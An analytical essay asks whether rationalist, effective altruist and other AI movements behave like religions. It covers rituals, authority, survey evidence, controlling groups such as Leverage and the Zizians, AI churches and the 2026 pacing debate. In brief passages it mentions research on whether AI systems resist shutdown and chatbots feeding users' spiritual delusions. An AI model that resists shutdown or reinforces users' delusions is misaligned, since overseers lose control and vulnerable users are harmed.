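University of Portsmouth's *A 1930s movement wanted to merge the US, Canada and Greenland* reasonably suggests that Musk probably knows about the movement, but that does not mean he believes in it. His grandfather, Haldeman, left Technocracy thirty years before Musk was born and died in a plane crash in 1974, when Musk was a small child. The trait Musk has praised in him is his appetite for risk. Musk also owes his fortune to the Price System, which the Technocrats wanted to abolish. Maréchal (2026) puts that fortune at more than $900 billion in *What Policymakers and the Public Need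 to Know*.

### The argument from function

Belief in AI can give followers a purpose and leaders authority. According to the argument from function, anything that does both works as a religion, whatever its content or origin.

Critics who call AI movements religious often quote Altman's 2013 blog post *Successful people*, in which he wrote that the founders who do best are trying to build "something closer to a religion" and discover that a company is the easiest way to do it. But he was discussing companies in general, two years before he helped found OpenAI. He thought the remark explained why founders who have abandoned their first idea rarely build big companies.

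*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) shows more directly how a belief can confer authority. It analyses two essays that present AGI as the next stage in thousands of years of human progress. If humanity was heading there anyway, decisions by particular companies and investors no longer look like choices that others could reasonably oppose. The Bolsheviks drew authority from the laws of history in much the same way, but so have many other politicians who claimed history was on their side.

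In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar and historian of religion at Yale, makes the most explicit case that AI movements are religious. He uses a test that an American judge proposed in *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979), a case about Transcendental Meditation. The judge considered whether a belief system addresses ultimate questions, offers comprehensive answers, and has outward signs of religion such as ceremonies or clergy. May concludes that effective altruism and rationalism pass this test because they have influential books, they discuss the fate of humanity, and many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, as many Christians tithe.

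May concedes that outward signs are the hardest part to satisfy, because these movements have no trained clergy. His case on the other two parts relies heavily on the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He attributes this belief to "many" effective altruists but gives no figure. People can also practise effective altruism, for example by donating a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets, without having any opinion about simulations.

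May wants policymakers to treat AI believers like religious groups, which are welcome in public debate but are not neutral experts. He cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens should justify laws with reasons others can share. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast that AI could transform the world by 2027 or 2028. A *New York Times* podcast introduced him as an AI researcher without mentioning his links to effective altruism.

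Disclosing such links makes sense, but Rawls's principle concerns the reasons people give, not the groups they belong to. If a Quaker opposes a missile because God forbids killing, others may not share her reason, but anyone can check her claim that the missile's guidance system fails one time in five. People who doubt Kokotajlo's forecast can likewise examine its assumptions or wait to see whether its predictions come true on the dates it gives.

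A belief can also give people purpose and authority because it is true. Doctors get both from knowing that antibiotics cure infections.

### Judging the forecasts

Torres argues that because longtermists give weight to the trillions of people who might live in the future, they could see even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction as justifying great harm to people alive now. Torres also asks what believers would refuse to do if they thought the result would be paradise.

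Brennan replies that people who worry about AI don't think the risk is tiny. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, reducing that chance to 9 per cent would save 80 million lives on average, without counting anyone in the future. The case for acting then depends mainly on the factual question of whether 10 per cent is anywhere near right. The Brooklyn Rail argues that the danger to ordinary morality is real, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who defended misusing his customers' money as a way of reducing long-term risks. Brennan answers that the movement condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes people who do wrong. A single case can show that the reasoning is dangerous when some people use it, but not how often people follow it.

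People inside the AI industry also criticize the evidence for the extinction forecast. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not provide the evidence its title calls for. It adds that the AI safety community has a central figure in Yudkowsky but no standard argument or single unifying text. Weber's theory of charisma would predict a central figure, but the lack of a standard argument makes orthodoxy hard to enforce. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the same book and treats its conclusion as open.

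The label "religion" adds little to such criticism, and people often use it as an insult. After someone threw a firebomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of the cult leader Charles Manson, although Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. Maréchal calls believers in superintelligence "kooks", including billionaires who want to build it. Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical", and Torres replies that there is good reason to be upset. An insult can be accurate, but when critics apply the same one to people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up, we learn very little about either group from it.

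### How AI movements differ from the earlier ones

Outsiders can check many claims about what AI can do. In May 2026, Prohl gave the expectation that AI would surpass the limits of human knowledge as an example of a narrative with religious overtones. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean's check does not depend on the authority of a priest or chief executive, whereas Enfantin's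 follower Lambert had been willing to let a priest correct the astronomers.

A correct forecast about mathematics does not confirm one about extinction or paradise. Howard Scott was right that the banks would close but wrong that the Price System was about to collapse, and his followers remembered the forecast he got right. Nobody has a comparable test for the largest claims about AI, and no one would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off, but an experiment on a present-day system can't settle what a much more capable one would do.

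The AI companies also compete in a market. Technocracy Inc. had a rival, the Continental Committee, but neither sold anything whose quality the public could judge. A customer who thinks one company's model writes bad code can quickly switch to another's. Staff can leave and find investors for a rival, as Anthropic's founders did, while the members who left Enfantin's church with Bazard had no such market to turn to.

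The earlier movements were usually short of money, except for the Soviet party, which controlled a state. *Le Globe* closed as funds ran out, and Comte lived on his followers' gifts. By contrast, SpaceX told investors in June 2026 that the technology industry was close to creating AGI or superintelligence, and by September its market value was more than $2 trillion, according to Maréchal. Large profits give customers and shareholders a reason to ask for results. They also give executives a reason to predict AGI whether or not they believe in it, so critics cannot infer faith from what they tell investors.

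Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators supervise a product and leave its makers free to believe what they like. None of the earlier movements was treated this way. France prosecuted the Saint-Simonians, Canada banned Technocracy Inc., and the Soviet party was itself the government. May worries that believers will capture the regulators, because effective altruists have funded university groups and many of the experts whom officials consult. Companies have more ordinary ways to influence governments. In September 2025, a microphone caught Mark Zuckerberg telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with," after he had promised $600 billion of investment at a White House dinner.

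## What surveys, fieldwork and incident reports show about AI movements

All four signs of a quasi-religious institution concern what people do, so judging whether AI movements show these signs requires evidence of how members behave, not arguments about their ideas. There is more of this evidence for rationalists than for accelerationists. Rationalists write about themselves constantly and let reporters into their events. Accelerationists have mostly left posts and manifestos, which show their opinions but not how they treat one another.

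### The Secular Solstice and the giving pledge

In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism for humanism, met with 19 friends in a New York apartment to try out a new holiday, Secular Solstice. They lit the room with plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers. On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people attended the Bay Area's version in a Berkeley theatre, with a live band and a choir of 28, as Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*. Other groups celebrate it in places including Texas, Britain, New Zealand and Russia.

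The evening moves from light to darkness and back. In 2025 the audience began with a Monty Python song, and the chandeliers dimmed a little with each sombre item. At the darkest point Arnold said that he didn't think humanity was going to make it and that this might be the last Solstice. The next songs were more defiant, and people switched their fairy lights back on. At the end they sang "Five Thousand Years", in which humans travel beyond Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

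This is certainly a rite, since people sing set songs every December to honour something. Anna Tchetchetkine, who helps direct the choir, told Royster that it feels "like something sacred to me, in a way". But attending doesn't commit anyone to a doctrine. Tchetchetkine finds extinction by AI plausible but is less pessimistic than Arnold, who had chosen the theme after years of leaving the planning to others. In feedback the organizers collected, a small minority said they felt alienated or annoyed, and Arnold wrote afterwards that it would not be healthy to make pessimism about AI the theme every year. Comte, by contrast, set the length of each prayer himself.

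Arnold designed the holiday for unbelievers in general, but it has come to mark membership of one community, the rationalists. Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice* (2014) presented it as an observance for atheists, humanists and other freethinkers, and Arnold once hoped it would become a mainstream holiday for them. He now accepts that it belongs largely to the rationalists, some of whom travel from Paris and Berlin to attend. Royster's account covers one evening in the movement's home city, in an unusually gloomy year, and cannot show how many rationalists stayed away.

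Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. About 10,000 people had done so by 2025. The pledge has a fixed wording and is a real sacrifice, since someone earning $60,000 gives up at least $6,000 a year. However, most people make it once, alone, on a website, and nobody can force them to keep it. It also doesn't commit them to any opinion about AI.

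### Who has authority

Arnold has called himself a "village priest", but he organizes events and helps run LessWrong rather than ruling on what anyone should believe. Yudkowsky would be the obvious person to do that, since his essays, known as the Sequences, brought the community together. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article by Brennan based on interviews with ten people, finds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in the role. He keeps out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his admirers to do anything except read his fiction. At the Berkeley Solstice he was one of several members who gave advice on living in a possibly doomed world. Howard Scott, by contrast, decided what counted as Technocracy and would probably not have shared the stage.

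Brennan is a rationalist and knows many of these people socially, which helped with access but may also have made the portrait kinder. The article still reports that many effective altruists informally defer to more experienced ones, which others in the movement have often criticized. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of several troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Someone who has stopped trusting ordinary experts may look for a person who is right more often.

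Money and jobs probably have more influence than any individual's prestige. Brennan describes people who lack the skills for AI safety work drifting from one small grant to the next, and asks rationalists to stop treating those who can't get such jobs as if their lives were pointless. Funders can discourage dissent without punishing it, because applicants can guess which opinions will help them, though nobody has measured how often they act on these guesses.

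Mollie Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023) that the movement presents itself to the public as a way of helping the global poor, while its core members care more about long-term risks, above all from AI. That would resemble the Saint-Simonians' system of degrees, which reserved the full doctrine for members who rose to the higher ones. But her evidence is mostly members' own writing, which can show what leaders wanted newcomers to see first, but not whether a student moved from malaria to AI because of an argument, a grant or new friends.

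### How much members disagree

In a 2021 survey, people working on long-term AI risk gave widely different estimates of the danger, which suggests that the movement did not enforce an orthodoxy about it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, asked about 117 of them how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The 44 who replied gave a median of 20 per cent, but individual answers ranged from under 5 per cent to over 90. Nearly two-thirds did not answer, so the true spread could be wider or narrower.

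The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such views change when people have to defend them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with good records on other questions. They read and argued for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

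The sceptics hardly moved either, which weakens the case for treating the worried group's stubbornness as a sign of faith. The two groups disagreed partly about how soon very bad outcomes might come. When the institute asked about such outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at about 40 per cent for the worried and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The study cannot show how ordinary members respond to criticism, because it had so few participants and the organizers had picked them for their disagreement.

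Published criticism is another test. A Christian who posted *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* on LessWrong objected to the holiday's "Overarching Narrative". One reader replied that preaching humility and acceptance instead of striving and heroism would defeat one of the holiday's core purposes. The critic did not expect to change the narrative, but LessWrong published both views. Brennan went further and wrote that the Sequences implicitly promise that a better way of thinking can solve all your problems, and that this promise is not true. Brennan's article also makes fun of Yudkowsky's fiction. The following spring, Religion News Service still described Brennan as deeply enmeshed in the Bay Area's rationalist scene.

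Members therefore do not protect the founder or his writings as sacred. Humanity's future is a better candidate for a sacred object. Mike Blume, who lived in an early rationalist group house, told Brennan that he got out of bed in the morning by thinking that the "lightcone", meaning the entire future of the observable universe, depended on it. But he drew the practical conclusion that he should learn to program.

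Rationalists do punish people informally. Members of organizations with a bad reputation find that they have to justify or apologize for their work at parties, so they go to fewer of them. The cause is usually the people they associate with rather than their opinions about doctrine, and no leader orders it.

### Groups that became controlling or violent

The wider community's tolerance did not extend to all the small groups within it. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, though some of the groups apparently did little harm.

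Leverage Research, an independent organization, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers charted one another's goals and beliefs, and questioned each other in sessions that could last six hours or more. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The word began as a metaphor, but many researchers came to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. The organization eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

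Most researchers lived together, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. One trainer who broke people down in long sessions could not sleep because her own sessions gave her panic attacks. Zoe Curzi, who had worked there, described lasting psychological harm in *My Experience with Leverage Research* (2021). Geoff Anders, the founder, responded the same month with a public letter offering sympathy and support. The original organization had dissolved in 2019, and the one that kept its name turned to the history of science.

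At its worst, Leverage had rites and supernatural beliefs but no common creed to enforce. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, and managers moved people who didn't fit into one group to another instead of dismissing them. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, relied much more on one man. Members thought he best understood their system of ideas, which borrowed from a role-playing game. Some later accused him of sexual and psychological abuse. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader asked several others what they thought and sent those who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Yet a former member cherished the times when the leader was away, and another discovered at the camp that he could manage a team of a dozen people.

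The most notorious case is the Zizians, as outsiders call a loose group around the blogger Ziz LaSota. Its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025, including those of two members. In February 2026, seven people were in jail in three states awaiting trial.

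| Accused | Charge | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | A 2022 attack on their landlord in California, Curtis Lind, during which another member, Emma Borhanian, died | Repeated postponements, with competency hearings for Dao (February 2026) |
| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind in January 2025 | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in Vermont in January 2025 | Not guilty plea; the judge suspended pretrial deadlines (early 2026) |
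| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents in Pennsylvania in December 2022 | Prosecutors filed charges in June 2026 |
| Ziz LaSota | Being an armed fugitive, a federal charge in Maryland | LaSota will represent herself (November 2026) |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | State gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | The court moved the trial from February to June 2026 |

These are accusations, and some of the evidence may be thin. The Pennsylvania prosecutor said he was certain that Zajko was in the house and had arranged her parents' deaths, but he could not name her alleged accomplices or say who fired (Keays 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). In a letter to the press the year before, Zajko had denied killing them. Investigators still had no "smoking gun" (Barmann 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). In LaSota's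 federal case, a judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation in March after LaSota's lawyer questioned whether she was fit to stand trial, according to The Banner. By 12 November she was preparing to represent herself (Fenton 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

### Why these groups, and how many stayed ordinary

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their beliefs came first, whereas many scholars think that isolation, lack of sleep and manipulation hold such groups together and that the beliefs are merely an excuse. Brennan says the Zizians' beliefs came first too. They had argued for years for a version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which one should always escalate when threatened. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to control him. If he committed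 the killing, which a court has yet to decide, this would be good evidence for the power of the idea. Brennan calls this explanation of the Zizians unequivocal, but the interviews don't justify that much confidence. Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of its inner life is speculative.

Two rationalist virtues make an unusual belief more dangerous. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing a goal even if it requires breaking the rules. Someone who lives by a mistaken decision theory, rather than just publishing a bad paper about it, may pick a fight with the police.

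People who think superintelligent AI is about to wipe out humanity, but who are too depressed or disorganized to help prevent it, have a strong reason to try anything that might fix them, including ten hours of amateur therapy. They can also justify almost any sacrifice. Some members of Black Lotus believed their leader would achieve great things once he recovered from depression, so no amount of time or money spent helping him seemed too much.

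Recruits' problems before joining do not clearly separate the troubled groups from the healthier ones. Many recruits were already ill, unemployed or cut off from their families, but Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he recovered there and learned a trade. Brennan finds a sharper difference in how people spent their days. Members of the troubled groups recalled tense ten-hour discussions, including one about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from the healthier groups remembered learning to drive, writing fiction, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

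The same difference appeared inside Leverage, where the group developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly ordinary while the groups devoted to psychological sessions did not. The Center for Applied Rationality also works on how people think, but it mostly tries its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and drops the techniques that don't seem to help. This supports the earlier finding that work outsiders can judge keeps a movement from turning inward. The evidence has the same weakness as before, since the steadier researchers may have chosen to work on the cryptocurrency.

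None of this shows that rationalists form such groups unusually often. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Nobody has counted all the comparable rationalist houses, camps and small organizations, including the ones that stayed ordinary, so the share that went bad is unknown. Six bad ones would be a fifth of the total if there have been 30, but 1 per cent if there have been 600. A comparison would also need the same figure for, say, yoga centres or student co-operatives, and nobody has counted those either.

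A person can commit violence without belonging to a group. The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. Religion News Service reported that he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky responded to the attack by saying that "only law can prevent extinction".

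### Churches of AI

A few groups openly call themselves religious, but there is little evidence that many people belong to them. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in 2015 to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining $175,172 to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced a revival and said that a couple of thousand people were involved. This is his own figure, and it isn't evidence that any of them ever attended a service.

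Theta Noir, an artist collective that appeared in the early 2020s, makes music and rituals for a future superintelligence it calls MENA. People may enjoy a chant at a performance without expecting MENA to arrive, so attendance is weak evidence that the group has a religious following.

The first adherents of the Church of Molt were AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. They wrote scriptures for it within days of the site's launch in late January 2026. People own the agents and can tell them what to post, so at least some of the theology may have been a human joke. The posts are also not evidence that the agents' owners believe the theology.

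Some users who develop spiritual beliefs with a chatbot change how they live. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published accounts by people whose partners or relatives had become convinced that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. That September, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the LessWrong writer Adele Lopez described users who shared such material in online communities, often with posts their chatbots had written about spirals and awakening. Each user usually starts with a private revelation, and no one has the authority to decide between them. The communities could become churches if members began to accept one person's chatbot as an authority over the others. For now their size is very hard to estimate, because one user with a chatbot can produce as much text as a large group.

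### The dispute over pacing AI

The largest public disagreement of 2026 was about how fast companies should develop AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed the call.

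They had not agreed on the details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would use the rules for their own benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted stricter limits and had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI.

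Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain, compares quarrels among AI believers to skirmishes between sects. The comparison has some merit, since the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over its attitude to safety, much as Bazard left Enfantin over marriage. But a schism divides people who had accepted a common authority, and Sacks and Sanders never shared one with Amodei. Each side is trying to win over legislators, who can pass part of a proposal and reject the rest. Companies also stand to gain or lose a lot of money from the result, which can explain their positions without reference to religion.

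The participants can also bargain over much of it. Legislators could change a 60-day wait to 30 or 120 days, whereas Bazard and Enfantin argued for months without reaching a compromise. Bargaining is harder for people who think superintelligence would kill everyone, because in their view a 90-day delay would only postpone it. They refuse to compromise because of their forecast, as would someone campaigning against a dam he expected to collapse.

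Even the laboratories' leaders disagree about what to measure. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.
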